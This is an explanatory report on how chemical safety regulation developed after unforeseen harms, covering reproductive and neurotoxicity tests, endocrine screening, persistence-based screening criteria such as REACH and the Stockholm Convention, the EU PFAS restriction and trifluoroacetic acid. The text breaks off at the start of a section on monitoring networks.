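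One reason for concern about the recovery date is a treaty exemption that lets manufacturers keep making ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that governments allowed this because they assumed only 0.5 percent of the feedstock would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that rising feedstock emissions and pollution from space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

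## Safety tests added after each surprise, 1937 to 2026

Under the Montreal Protocol, every chemical that damages ozone has an ozone-depletion potential. This is the amount of ozone that a kilogram of the chemical destroys, divided by the amount that a kilogram of CFC-11 destroys. No regulator asked for such a figure before 1974, because nobody had suggested that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. Governments have responded to other unexpected harms in much the same way, by adding a check once they knew about the harm:

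| Surprise | What it revealed | Test or check added | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Fatal poisoning by a solvent in a medicine | Proof of safety before a drug goes on sale in the US, 1938 | 1 |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Malformed limbs and organs in babies | Three-part reproductive studies for US drugs, 1966 | 5 |
| Diethylstilbestrol, 1971 | Cancer in daughters exposed before birth | Updated two-generation reproductive study for US pesticides, 1998 | 27 |
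| Ozone depletion, 1974 | Damage far from anyone using the product | Ozone-depletion potential, in the Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| Low-level lead, 1979 | Lower IQ in children who looked healthy | Developmental neurotoxicity study: US 1991, international 2007 | 12 and 28 |
| Endocrine disruption, 1991 | Interference with hormones in wildlife and people | First US orders for hormone screening, 2009 | 18 |

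The intervals in the last column depend on which events one counts. Doctors in Japan, for example, had recognised brain damage in babies exposed to methylmercury before birth by the early 1960s, well before the 1979 study of lead in children's teeth. The intervals also start when someone discovered the harm, which could be long after the product went on sale. Drivers had been burning leaded gasoline for 68 years when the United States adopted a standard test for damage to the developing brain.

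The interval between a harm and a new safety test was shortest in the case where people died most quickly. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a sweet solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the syrup's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Investigators could trace the deaths to the syrup within weeks, and toxicologists already knew how to test whether a substance was lethal by feeding it to animals.

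Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, was much harder to link to its effects. Doctors prescribed it to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, although a trial in 1953 found it did not work. In 1971 doctors in Boston reported a rare vaginal cancer in eight young women, and the mothers of seven had taken the drug while pregnant. The two-generation study in the table only partly addresses this case. Researchers dose rats, raise their offspring and breed them in turn. This can reveal damage to fertility and sexual development, but they use too few animals, and follow them too briefly, to find a rare cancer.

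### Thalidomide and tests in pregnant animals

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. The drug seemed remarkably safe because the company's scientists had found no oral dose that killed mice, rats, guinea pigs or rabbits. They had not tested it in pregnant animals. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, thalidomide had injured an estimated 10,000 or more babies, many of whom had very short arms or legs.

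It was conceivable that a drug could harm an unborn child. Researchers had been causing malformations in animals with poor diets and chemicals since the 1930s and 1940s, and some companies had tested other drugs in pregnant animals during the 1950s. Thalidomide therefore resembles lead more than CFCs, although Yandell Henderson and Alice Hamilton had warned about leaded gasoline specifically, and no one had given such a warning about thalidomide.

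In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve thalidomide because she found the safety data inadequate. In 1966 the FDA issued guidelines for three kinds of reproductive study:

| Study | When the animals get the drug | What researchers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility | Males for at least 60 days and females for 14 days before mating | Failure to mate or conceive, and loss of embryos |
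| Malformation | While the embryo's organs are forming | Dead fetuses and defects of the skeleton and organs |
| Birth and nursing | From late pregnancy until weaning | Difficult births, and poor survival and growth of the young |

A malformation study can fail to detect a drug's harm if it doses animals at the wrong time in pregnancy or uses the wrong species. Thalidomide causes its typical defects when a woman takes it between about 20 and 36 days after conception, so a study that started dosing late in pregnancy would miss them. Rats given thalidomide rarely have young with the limb defects, but George Somers, who worked for the drug's British distributor, produced them in rabbits in 1962. If Grünenthal had tested thalidomide in pregnant rats alone, it might well have found nothing. The FDA asked for malformation studies in at least two species, usually a rodent and a rabbit.

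### Testing the developing brain

A study designed to find malformed limbs can miss a child or animal that looks normal but learns slowly. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a draft method for detecting such effects in 1986, and the final version in 1991. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its own version, Test Guideline 426, in 2007. OECD members accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow agreed methods.

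The OECD's *Test No. 426* calls for daily doses to pregnant animals, preferably rats, from the sixth day of pregnancy until the pups are 21 days old. Researchers use at least three dose levels and an untreated control group, with about 20 litters in each. According to *A Retrospective Performance Assessment of the Developmental Neurotoxicity Study* (Makris, Raffaele and colleagues, 2008), researchers then pick pups at random from every litter and follow them into adulthood. They record growth and physical development, measure how much the animals move and how they react to sounds, and test learning and memory. At the end they weigh the brains and examine the tissue.

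In 1989 the EPA brought experts together to judge whether this method would have detected chemicals known to harm children's brains. They concluded that it would have detected all those they considered, including lead, methylmercury and alcohol. Because they were working from data on known harms, this is weaker evidence than a blind trial would have been. They also expected the effects, and the doses that caused them, to differ between species.

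Flagging lead as a hazard is easier than measuring its effect at low doses. With 20 litters in each group, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between groups. On an IQ scale that would be 13 points, far more than the losses researchers have found in children with ordinary exposure to lead. Laboratory rats vary less than children do and get much larger doses, so the study is more likely to detect an effect than this comparison implies. But toxicologists would still have had to estimate the effect on children from results in rats given high doses.

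Few chemicals have gone through the test. Makris and colleagues counted about 114 studies by early 2006, some of them repeats on the same chemical, when more than 80,000 chemicals were in use. Regulators usually ask for the test only when other evidence suggests that a chemical may affect the nervous system. Companies had sent the EPA about 75 studies of pesticides by August 2006, and a survey found that the agency had considered the results for 58 of these chemicals. The results helped set exposure limits for eight of them. Four of those limits were based at least partly on effects that no other standard test measured, such as changes in learning or in the size of parts of the brain.

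Some critics think the test is too insensitive, especially to problems with learning, while others think it raises too many false alarms. PETA (2021), which campaigns against animal testing, says in an affidavit that the method never went through a formal validation study. Makris and colleagues, who prepared their review to support the OECD guideline, point to decades of trials in which different laboratories got similar results. Those trials mostly covered individual parts of the method. They are good evidence that laboratories can measure a rat's behaviour reliably, but weaker evidence that the whole study predicts harm in children.

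Toxicologists have since developed a battery of tests on human and rat cells. They add a chemical to the cells and see whether it disturbs the steps of brain development, in which cells multiply, move into place, become nerve cells, grow connections and begin to fire together. The OECD's *In vitro assays for developmental neurotoxicity* presents this work as a response to the limits of relying on animal studies alone. A laboratory can test many chemicals on cells in the time one rat study takes. However, tests on cells cannot show whether an animal learns, and they may miss a chemical that harms the brain indirectly, for example by lowering the mother's thyroid hormone.

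### Three decades of endocrine screening

In 1991 scientists meeting in Wisconsin introduced the term "endocrine disruption" for the way some chemicals mimic or block hormones. Five years later Congress told the EPA to screen all pesticide chemicals for effects like those of oestrogen, and to have the programme running by August 1999.

In 1998 the EPA decided to cover androgens (male sex hormones) and thyroid hormones as well as estrogen, and to look for effects in wildlife. The EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023) explains that these hormones were among the best studied of the roughly 50 known in vertebrates. The agency planned two stages of testing. Tier 1 has 11 tests, six in live animals and five in cells or tissues, which show whether a chemical can interact with one of the three hormone systems. Tier 2 uses longer animal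 studies to show whether the interaction does harm, and at what dose.

The law required validated tests, but none of the Tier 1 tests had been validated when Congress passed it. *Failure to Launch* (2022), a critical history of the programme, describes the delays. In 1999 the EPA promised to validate nine tests within two years. Environmental groups sued the agency that August, and in 2001 the agency agreed to new deadlines, all of which it missed. It finished validating the Tier 1 tests in 2008, five years late.

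The EPA ordered the first tests in October 2009, for 67 chemicals. Manufacturers withdrew 15 of these from the market or stopped making them. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA Continues Chemical Screening Tests* (2015), the agency released its findings on the other 52 on 30 June 2015, almost 19 years after the law passed. It recommended Tier 2 tests for 18 pesticides. In 2021 its inspector general was still asking it to order those tests or explain why it no longer needed them.

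In December 2022 farmworker and environmental groups sued again. They said in their complaint that the EPA had not begun endocrine testing for about 96 percent of registered pesticides (quoted in Seltenrich 2023). The agency settled in December 2024, by which time it had demanded data on 24 high-priority pesticides (EPA 2025). The deadlines listed in EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Data Call-In (DCI) Notices* fall in autumn 2028, 32 years after the law passed. Many manufacturers have asked the agency to waive some of the tests.

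Progress on lower-priority pesticides has been slower still. The EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists more than 200 of them, and by 31 March 2026 the agency had demanded new data on one, the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. In August 2026 the EPA still said on its website that it was "rebuilding" the screening programme.

*Failure to Launch* found no pesticide that the EPA had regulated as an endocrine disruptor. The EPA responds that it often protects people from hormonal effects without using that label. It bases exposure limits on the most sensitive effect, and those limits should also prevent hormonal effects that need a higher dose. Since about 1998, it has also asked makers of new pesticides for a reproductive study that covers oestrogen and androgen effects. For the insecticide fipronil, it based most of its assessment on damage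 to the thyroid. This response is reasonable for pesticides with complete data, but not for older pesticides for which the agency lacks adequate studies.

### Why new tests come late

New tests are expensive, and their benefits are uncertain. ConductScreen, which sells an alternative to the rat study of brain development, says in its *Context of Use Explorer* that the rat study costs 1 to 2 million dollars and takes six months or more per chemical. The company has an interest in making the study look expensive, but Makris and colleagues also call it costly and slow. At ConductScreen's price, testing 1,000 chemicals would cost 1 to 2 billion dollars. It would also take about 80,000 litters, or 640,000 pups if laboratories kept eight from each.

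Laboratories and regulators can handle only a limited number of studies at once. The EPA said in 2023 that ordering endocrine tests for hundreds of pesticides at once could overwhelm laboratories, and that it did not have the staff or money to review every pesticide immediately. It has also blamed a lack of quick, cheap methods, little support from its leaders, and repeated White House proposals to eliminate the endocrine testing programme's budget.

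Validation takes years because several laboratories must show that they get the same result from the same chemical. The OECD began work on its brain-development test in 1995 and adopted it 12 years later, even though the test was based on an existing American method. A validation study also needs reference chemicals already known to cause the harm, so that scientists can check whether the test detects it. For example, six American laboratories used methylmercury and amphetamine when they compared behavioural tests between 1978 and 1984. In 1930 nobody could have validated a test for ozone depletion, because no chemical was known to cause it.

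A regulator must also justify the expense to manufacturers, legislators and courts. This is easier after people have been injured, which is one reason Congress acted so quickly in 1938 and the FDA's reproductive studies followed thalidomide.

### What the added tests can catch

Adding tests after each surprise has prevented harm, because old dangers return. Before the acne drug isotretinoin went on sale in the United States in 1982, its makers knew from animal studies that it caused birth defects, so they could warn women not to take it during pregnancy. Some women took it anyway and had babies with defects, but doctors knew of the danger from the start. Diethylene glycol has kept killing people where manufacturers did not check for it. In 2022 about 70 children died in The Gambia after taking syrups contaminated with it and a related solvent.

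Some of the added tests also detect more than the harm that prompted them. In a reproductive study, researchers check whether animals bear healthy young, so they can find a harmful chemical without knowing how it works. A study of brain development can likewise reveal poor learning from any cause. Such a study would probably have given toxicologists in 1925 good reason to worry about lead.

None of these animal studies would have detected the damage CFCs do to ozone. A new check can also miss a different harm, as it did with the chemicals that replaced CFCs. HFC-134a, a refrigerant without chlorine, does almost no damage to ozone, so a regulator who looked only at ozone-depletion potential would have considered it harmless. But over a century, a kilogram of it warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Scientists knew about this effect when companies adopted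 HFC-134a, which was still an improvement because CFC-12 warms the climate several times more. Governments agreed in 2016 to reduce the use of gases like HFC-134a.

Critics of reactive testing argue that the required tests always address the previous surprise. Endocrine screening covers three hormone systems because scientists had studied them most, but other hormones may matter as much. Researchers have asked for the brain-development study to include tests of social behaviour and of changes in old age. Each addition would make the study slower and more expensive, so laboratories could test fewer chemicals with the same money.

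### New hazard classes and fewer animals

In 2023 the European Union added new hazard classes to its rules for labelling chemicals. Two cover endocrine disruption, one in people and one in the environment. The others cover chemicals that persist and either build up in living things or move easily through water. The classes have applied to newly marketed substances since 1 May 2025, and companies have until 1 November 2026 to classify substances that were already on the market.

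The European rules require companies to classify their products from existing evidence, but not to run new tests. This avoids much of the delay that held up the American programme. It also means that a chemical nobody has studied for hormonal effects may carry no warning.

In the United States, regulators have recently put most of their effort into replacing animal tests. On 2 June 2026 the EPA added 13 methods to its list of accepted alternatives, including tests for eye damage, skin allergies and reactions to light, and repeated its goal of ending tests on mammals by 2035, according to National Law Review's *EPA Updates New Approach Methods to Replace Animal Testing for Chemical Assessments* (2026). In August the agency adopted a method that uses human airway tissue to assess lung irritation from detergents, and a formula that estimates how poisonous some pesticide mixtures are from their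 ingredients. National Law Review's *EPA Announces Two Scientific Advances Designed to Modernize Safety Reviews* (2026) describes both. These methods are faster and cheaper, but they test for harms that regulators already looked for.

Cheap cell tests could help most with the thousands of chemicals that have little or no safety data. The EPA has used computer models based on cell tests to check more than 1,800 chemicals for oestrogen and androgen activity, far more than it has checked with the full set of Tier 1 tests. But each cell test measures a particular biological change. If regulators drop whole-animal studies before they have a broad enough set of replacements, they may miss effects that nobody thought to test for.

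The OECD has meanwhile kept improving animal methods, and updated Test Guideline 443 in 2025 (OECD, 2026). Researchers using this guideline follow one generation of offspring in detail and can set aside some of the pups for tests of the brain and behaviour, which uses fewer animals than a separate study would.

According to National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the US EPA will probably issue few or no further test orders for industrial chemicals until it has reviewed existing health and safety studies, which companies do not have to submit until 2027.

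## Screening chemicals by persistence, accumulation and quantity, 1970s to 2026

A longer list of tests can still miss a harm that nobody has thought of. Some chemists have therefore proposed caution with any substance that lasts a long time, spreads widely and is produced in bulk, even if nobody knows what harm it might do. This approach, called hazard-neutral screening, is based on the worry that if someone discovers a harm decades later, the substance will still be in the environment and nobody will be able to collect it.

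Governments first regulated persistence because some detergents broke down so slowly that rivers foamed. *Persistence Assessment of Chemicals*, a 2026 review, dates the first rules on these detergents to the early 1960s. Concern then spread to the insecticide DDT and to PCBs, oily compounds used in electrical equipment. In 1971 a chemist at 3M discussed a claim that fluorocarbons had "no natural sink." *Is Persistence a Hazard?* (Scheringer and Cousins, 2026) cites general warnings from 1972 and 1977 about persistent chemicals.

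### How lifetime determines the stock

Suppose companies release the same amount of a substance every year, and the average molecule lasts for a fixed time before it breaks down. The amount in the environment grows until as much breaks down each year as people release. At that point, known as the steady state:

stock = emissions × lifetime

The world released about 400,000 tonnes of CFC-12 a year in the mid-1970s. At that rate, a chemical with a lifetime of 100 years would eventually build up to a stock of 40 million tonnes, while one with a lifetime of 10 days would level off at about 11,000 tonnes.

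The long-lived substance takes a long time to reach its steady state. If E is the yearly release and τ the lifetime, the stock after t years is:

stock = E × τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

After ten years this gives about 3.8 million tonnes. That is almost everything released so far, but less than a tenth of the 40 million tonnes that would eventually build up if releases continued at the same rate. A scientist who looked for damage in year ten and found none would have learned little about the damage at 40 million tonnes.

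Once releases stop, the stock shrinks by a factor of e^(−t/τ). Starting from the steady state, the two substances decline very differently:

| Time since releases stopped | 100-year lifetime (tonnes) | 10-day lifetime (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 million | 11,000 |
| 10 days | 40 million | 4,000 |
| 1 year | 39.6 million | Practically none |
| 10 years | 36.2 million | Practically none |
| 50 years | 24.3 million | Practically none |
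| 100 years | 14.7 million | Practically none |

The short-lived substance falls below 1 percent of its starting level in 46 days, while the long-lived one takes 460 years. If scientists discovered the harm in year 40 and every factory closed that day, about 13 million tonnes of the long-lived substance would already be in the environment, and 8 million would remain 50 years later.

Emissions and lifetime matter equally for the size of the final stock, because the formula multiplies them. Once emissions stop, only lifetime affects how fast the stock falls. A regulator can cut emissions after discovering a harm but cannot change the lifetime, which depends on the molecule.

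### The European and international criteria

The European Union's main chemicals law, REACH, turns these ideas into numerical limits. It identifies substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) or very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). The Stockholm Convention, a treaty adopted in 2001 to control long-lived organic pollutants, uses similar limits.

Persistence is expressed as a half-life, the time in which half of a substance breaks down. The half-life is about 0.69 times the average lifetime. Bioaccumulation is the build-up of a substance in living things to higher levels than in their surroundings. The usual measure is the bioconcentration factor, the concentration in a fish or other water animal divided by the concentration in the water. At a factor of 2,000, a fish in water with 1 microgram of a chemical per litre would contain about 2 milligrams of it per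 kilogram of body weight.

| Criterion | EU: PBT | EU: vPvB | Stockholm Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | Over 60 days | Over 60 days | Over 2 months |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days | Over 2 months |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days | Over 6 months |
| Half-life in freshwater sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days | Over 6 months |
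| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days | Over 6 months |
| Bioconcentration factor | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Evidence of harm | Required | Not required | Required |

A substance counts as persistent if it exceeds any one of the half-lives. For a PBT substance, the evidence of harm can be damage to water animals at very low concentrations or a classification for effects such as cancer or reproductive harm. A vPvB substance needs no such evidence, so this rule is the closest of the three to hazard-neutral screening. The EU can list either kind as a substance of very high concern and may then require companies to get permission to use it.

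The Stockholm Convention also screens chemicals for their ability to travel far from their source, as shown, for example, by a half-life in air of more than two days. If nobody has measured bioconcentration, countries can use a laboratory figure called log Kow, which measures how much more readily a chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. The treaty's limit is a log Kow of 5, which means the chemical dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol. Countries can also nominate a chemical that is "otherwise sufficiently persistent" even if it meets none of the half-life limits.

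These limits came partly from earlier surprises with pollutants such as DDT and PCBs, which build up in fat and harm animals at the top of the food chain. The convention's drafters were worried about such pollutants and made bioaccumulation a condition for passing the first stage, so a long-lived chemical that did not build up in animals would usually go no further.

REACH uses quantity to decide how much testing a company must do. The limits apply to each company's production or imports of a substance:

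| Tonnes per year | Main information added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Acute toxicity, irritation, mutations in bacteria, breakdown by microbes |
| 10 to 100 | 28-day animal study, screening for reproductive harm, PBT and vPvB assessment |
| 100 to 1,000 | 90-day animal study, malformations in one species, accumulation in fish |
| 1,000 or more | Malformations in a second species, extended reproductive study |

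Quantity is easy to measure and roughly reflects how many people a substance could reach. Some governments now use the computing power needed to train an AI model in a similar way. But animal studies of chemicals look for known kinds of harm, so making more of a chemical mainly leads to more toxicology tests.

### CFC-12 and tetraethyl lead under the modern rules

One might expect CFC-12 to exceed the treaty's limits for persistence, but it clearly does not exceed those for bioaccumulation. Its log Kow is about 2.2, which means it dissolves roughly 160 times more readily in octanol than in water, far below the treaty's threshold of 100,000 times. An animal that breathes it in soon breathes most of it out.

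The first half is probably right too, but the European limits are poorly suited to a gas. CFC-12 lasts about a century on average in the atmosphere, which corresponds to a half-life of about 26,000 days, more than 400 times the 60-day limit for water. But REACH sets no half-life limit for air, so a chemist would have to show that CFC-12 also lasts in water, and in practice the gas escapes from water into the air. Chemists had found that its close relative CFC-11 reacted with water too slowly to measure, so a regulator would probably have accepted that CFC-12 was very persistent. A laboratory could easily have produced this evidence in 1930.

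CFC-12 would nevertheless have fallen outside both EU categories because it does not bioaccumulate. It would have met the Stockholm Convention's criteria for persistence and long-range transport, but not those for bioaccumulation or evidence of harm.

Screening would have missed tetraethyl lead for a different reason. Engines burned almost all of it, and the exhaust carried mainly inorganic lead salts. The EU criteria cover organic compounds that contain metals, but not inorganic substances. An official could therefore have assessed tetraethyl lead and had no reason under these rules to consider the lead dust that exhaust left on streets. Tetraethyl lead itself breaks down within hours in sunlit air, though more slowly in dark water.

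It makes sense to treat metals separately because they are elements and never break down. A rule based on half-life would flag every metal, including iron and calcium as well as lead. Bioconcentration is also a poor guide for metals because animals regulate how much of some of them they take up.

The tonnage rules would have worked better for lead. American drivers bought about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline in its first 27 months. At one part in 1,300, that contained some 1,400 tonnes of tetraethyl lead, or roughly 640 tonnes a year, enough for the second-highest level of testing. If all American gasoline had contained lead, as Joseph Aub of Harvard assumed in his 1925 estimate, the total would have been over 70,000 tonnes a year, enough for the highest level. At that level, regulators can ask for tests of the developing brain if they have reason for concern, and the delirium among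 workers at Bayway would have been such a reason.

| Rule | CFC-12 | Tetraethyl lead |
|---|---|---|
| EU PBT | Missed: no bioaccumulation or known toxicity | Missed: lead in exhaust is inorganic |
| EU vPvB | Missed: no bioaccumulation | Missed: lead in exhaust is inorganic |
| Stockholm Convention | Missed: no bioaccumulation or known harm | Missed: the treaty covers organic pollutants |
| Highest REACH tonnage level | More toxicity tests, none for ozone | Probably caught, if regulators asked for brain tests |
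| High persistence alone | Caught | Caught only if the rule included metals |

In 2023 the EU added a hazard class for very persistent and very mobile substances (vPvM), which might have covered CFC-12. A mobile substance sticks weakly to soil and so can reach groundwater. A chemical with CFC-12's log Kow is usually mobile and may be very mobile, and the class requires no evidence of toxicity. But officials designed it to protect drinking water, so a warning about CFC-12 would have led scientists to test groundwater rather than study the atmosphere.

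### Screening for harm on a planetary scale

MacLeod and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying chemicals that are planetary boundary threats*, tried to describe the next CFC in advance. Planetary boundaries are limits on changes to the Earth, such as ozone loss, beyond which conditions may become unsafe for people. MacLeod and colleagues started from three conditions, all of which a chemical must meet to be an unknown threat of this kind:

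- It disrupts a vital process of the Earth system in a way nobody knows about.
- Nobody discovers the disruption until it is a problem for the whole planet.
- The disruption is hard to reverse.

For each condition, they imagined how a chemical could meet it and then worked out what properties such a chemical would have. CFC-12 met all three conditions before 1974.

Chemists can use persistence as a stand-in to screen for the last condition, and they can estimate from a chemical's properties whether it will spread around the world. The first condition is much harder to screen for, because the effect is unknown and chemists would need to know what to measure. MacLeod and colleagues therefore favoured ranking chemicals by how widely they would spread and how long they would last, while other scientists watched the Earth's vital processes for unexpected changes.

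Other researchers later applied this approach to 464 chemicals named in a report on Arctic pollution. They looked for airborne and waterborne persistent contaminants, and did not require either kind to bioaccumulate. CFC-12 would belong to the airborne group.

Cousins and other chemists have proposed that high persistence alone should be enough for regulators to act. *Scientific concepts and methods for moving persistence assessments into the 21st century* calls this the "persistence-sufficient approach." Scheringer and Cousins defend it by arguing that persistence should count as a hazard. Toxicologists normally count it as part of exposure, which companies can control by changing how they use a chemical, but persistence comes from the structure of the molecule and stays the same however people use it.

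They also point out that regulators often lower the limits for persistent chemicals as they learn more. In 2002 West Virginia's guideline for PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings, was 150 micrograms per litre of drinking water. The US Environmental Protection Agency's later national limit is 4 nanograms per litre, which is 37,500 times lower. This is one of the most extreme cases, and it compares an early state guideline with a national standard. Limits have also fallen for lead, whose toxicity was never in doubt. The case for screening by persistence depends more on the PFOA still being in the water when its limit fell than on how far the limit fell.

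### Useful materials and false alarms

Critics reply that many harmless things are persistent. *The PFAS Conundrum*, a 2025 critique of Europe's proposed ban on fluorinated chemicals, argues that persistence is a physical and chemical property that does not indicate toxicity. It gives the example of iron, which can carry oxygen in the blood partly because it persists. On this view, a regulator should consider persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity together.

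Scheringer and Cousins have heard a similar objection about sand, water and nitrogen. They answer that their proposal concerns non-polymer organic chemicals, nearly all of which are toxic at some dose. Persistence raises the dose over time, so more people may eventually receive a harmful one.

This answer works well for chemicals that poison people, but it would have been a poor reason to restrict CFC-12, which damaged ozone at concentrations far too low to poison anyone. The example of CFC-12 supports caution about persistent chemicals only if one also worries about effects other than toxicity, as MacLeod and colleagues do.

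A rule based on persistence would flag many more substances. *Priorisierte PMT/vPvM-Stoffe in der REACH-Registrierungsdatenbank* (2023), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, lists 343 registered substances that meet its criteria for being persistent, mobile and toxic (PMT) or very persistent and very mobile (vPvM). It also lists 474 that are persistent and mobile but have not been firmly shown to be toxic. Acting on these as well would more than double the number of substances covered. Some of the 474 may be harmless, but no one can say how many, because many are in this group only for lack of good toxicity data.

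Even persistence is often unknown. *Assessing the Persistence and Mobility of Organic Substances to Protect Freshwater Resources* found missing or conflicting data for 41 percent of the chemical structures registered under REACH, and could classify another 32 percent only as potentially persistent. For structures above 10 tonnes a year, the figures were lower, at 20 and 26 percent, largely because companies must assess persistence and bioaccumulation above that quantity.

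Tolls (2022), in *Making persistence assessment work*, doubted that there were enough experts to assess the approximately 8,600 registered substances that might need it. Tolls worked for Henkel, which makes detergents and adhesives, but the concern is reasonable given how long endocrine screening has taken. Even so, testing a substance's persistence is much less work than testing every way it might harm someone.

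Persistence is also the reason some products work. Medical implants and cable insulation would be of little use if they fell apart, and Scheringer and Cousins accept that replacing such materials is a real design problem. Regulators can reduce the conflict by considering how a product is used. For example, a rule against deliberately releasing persistent gases could have kept CFCs out of spray cans, a major source of the pollution, while letting people keep safer refrigerators.

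### The European PFAS restriction

The largest test of these ideas is the EU's proposal to restrict per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a group of more than 10,000 chemicals that includes PFOA. Companies use them in waterproof jackets, food packaging, refrigerants, medical devices and computer chips. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed an almost complete ban in 2023.

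The proposal covers any substance with at least one carbon atom that carries three fluorine atoms, or two fluorine atoms in the middle of a chain, without hydrogen, chlorine, bromine or iodine on the same carbon. It leaves out a few groups that fit this description but break down fully. Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026) explains that these groups do not raise the concern about high persistence. The definition would exclude CFC-12, because its one carbon atom also carries chlorine. The ban would also not cover a new persistent chemical from another family.

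Regulating the whole group partly addresses the problem of bad substitutes. When governments restrict one chemical, companies often switch to a close relative that nobody has tested. *The Dose Makes the Poison* describes how manufacturers moved from persistent chlorine compounds to bromine compounds, some of which governments later added to the list of persistent pollutants. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* gives another example, the replacement of bisphenol A with bisphenol S, and recommends assuming that untested members of a class resemble the tested ones. That assumption prevents some bad substitutions but can also lead to restrictions on safe members of the class.

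Fluoropolymers, the large molecules in non-stick pans and many industrial seals, are the most disputed PFAS. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee acknowledged that there was little evidence that they move through the environment, build up in living things or cause toxic effects. It kept them in the proposal because making and disposing of them releases smaller PFAS.

The committee estimated that a broad restriction could cut PFAS emissions by about 96 percent over 30 years, according to Mondaq's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). The agency's economic committee thought an immediate full ban would probably cost too much for the benefit. Its final opinion of 19 November 2026 supported a ban on PFAS as a group, with exemptions for particular uses and a standard 18-month transition. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH*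 (2026) notes that the committee did not assess eight sectors in detail, including military uses and some medical ones, and recommended temporary exemptions for them.

The European Commission must now draft the rule, and member states will vote on it. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the legislation is expected in early 2027. The day before the economic committee's opinion, the EU's auditors criticised the slow pace. Rhein-Zeitung's *Chemikalien* (2026) reports that the auditors found companies had never registered most PFAS, which left officials with little information about the dangers. This is a weakness of the quantity rules. They apply to one substance and one company at a time, so thousands of related chemicals can each stay below a limit while the total keeps growing.

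### Trifluoroacetic acid

Some refrigerants that replaced CFCs break down quickly into a chemical that persists. HFO-1234yf, now common in car air conditioners, lasts less than two weeks in the air. It does no significant damage to ozone and barely warms the climate. When it breaks down, nearly every molecule becomes trifluoroacetic acid (TFA). Rain washes the TFA into soil and water, where it does not noticeably break down.

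A molecule of the acid weighs almost the same as a molecule of the gas, so each tonne of gas becomes about a tonne of acid. If companies released 400,000 tonnes of the gas a year, only about 11,000 to 13,000 tonnes would be in the air at any time, but almost 4 million tonnes of acid would have built up after ten years. A persistence test therefore has to include a chemical's breakdown products, which REACH requires companies to consider.

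Actual amounts are much smaller. Antena 3's *Un compus chimic detectat în apa de la robinet* reports a Lancaster University estimate that more than 335,000 tonnes of TFA fell to Earth's surface between 2000 and 2022, mainly from refrigerants and some pharmaceutical chemicals. Pesticides are another source. In December 2025 France's health agency reported finding the acid in 92 percent of the water samples it analysed, and ordinary treatment plants cannot remove it.

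The scientists who assess environmental effects for the Montreal Protocol long considered the risk from TFA very low, because concentrations were far below those that harmed living things. But Pesticide Action Network Europe calls TFA a "planetary" threat in The Straits Times' *‘Forever chemical’ TFA toxic for human reproduction, says EU agency*.

New animal studies have given more reason for concern about TFA. In June 2026 the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee unanimously recommended classifying it as toxic to reproduction because of its effects on fetal development, according to ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026). The committee also recommended the PMT and vPvM classes. The recommendation is not binding, according to Food Packaging Forum's *ECHA committee recommends stricter hazard classification of forever chemical TFA* (2026), and the European Commission will decide on it separately from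 the PFAS restriction.

The classification describes a hazard, so it does not show that present amounts are harming anyone. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lowered the acceptable daily intake from 0.05 to 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to *PLS*, a plain-language summary of its 2026 assessment. The most sensitive effect was a change in thyroid hormones. EFSA included an extra safety factor of 5 because it had no long-term cancer studies and few data on immune effects during development.

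Under the new limit, an adult weighing 60 kilograms could take in 0.84 milligrams a day. Ignoring food, an adult who drank two litres of water daily would reach that limit if the water contained about 420 micrograms per litre. A 5-kilogram baby drinking three-quarters of a litre would reach its own limit at about 93 micrograms per litre. European tap water typically contains around 1 microgram per litre, which still leaves a wide margin. People who think the risk is low can reasonably cite this margin, but those who want action now can reply that it will keep shrinking and that nobody has a practical way to restore it.

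Umweltbundesamt's *German agencies classify TFA as toxic substance* lists hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, ammonia and air as refrigerants already on the market that do not form TFA. Hydrocarbons burn and ammonia is poisonous, but modern equipment can use them much more safely than 1920s refrigerators did. Neither leaves a pollutant that lasts for centuries if it leaks.

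## Unplanned discoveries and the monitoring networks that followed, 1966 to 2026

In the mid-1960s the Swedish chemist Sören Jensen was measuring the insecticide DDT in wildlife with James Lovelock's electron capture detector when he noticed signals that did not match DDT. According to Stockholm University's *In Memoriam*, he used a mass spectrometer to identify the unknown substances as PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls). Manufacturers had been selling PCBs for more than thirty years.

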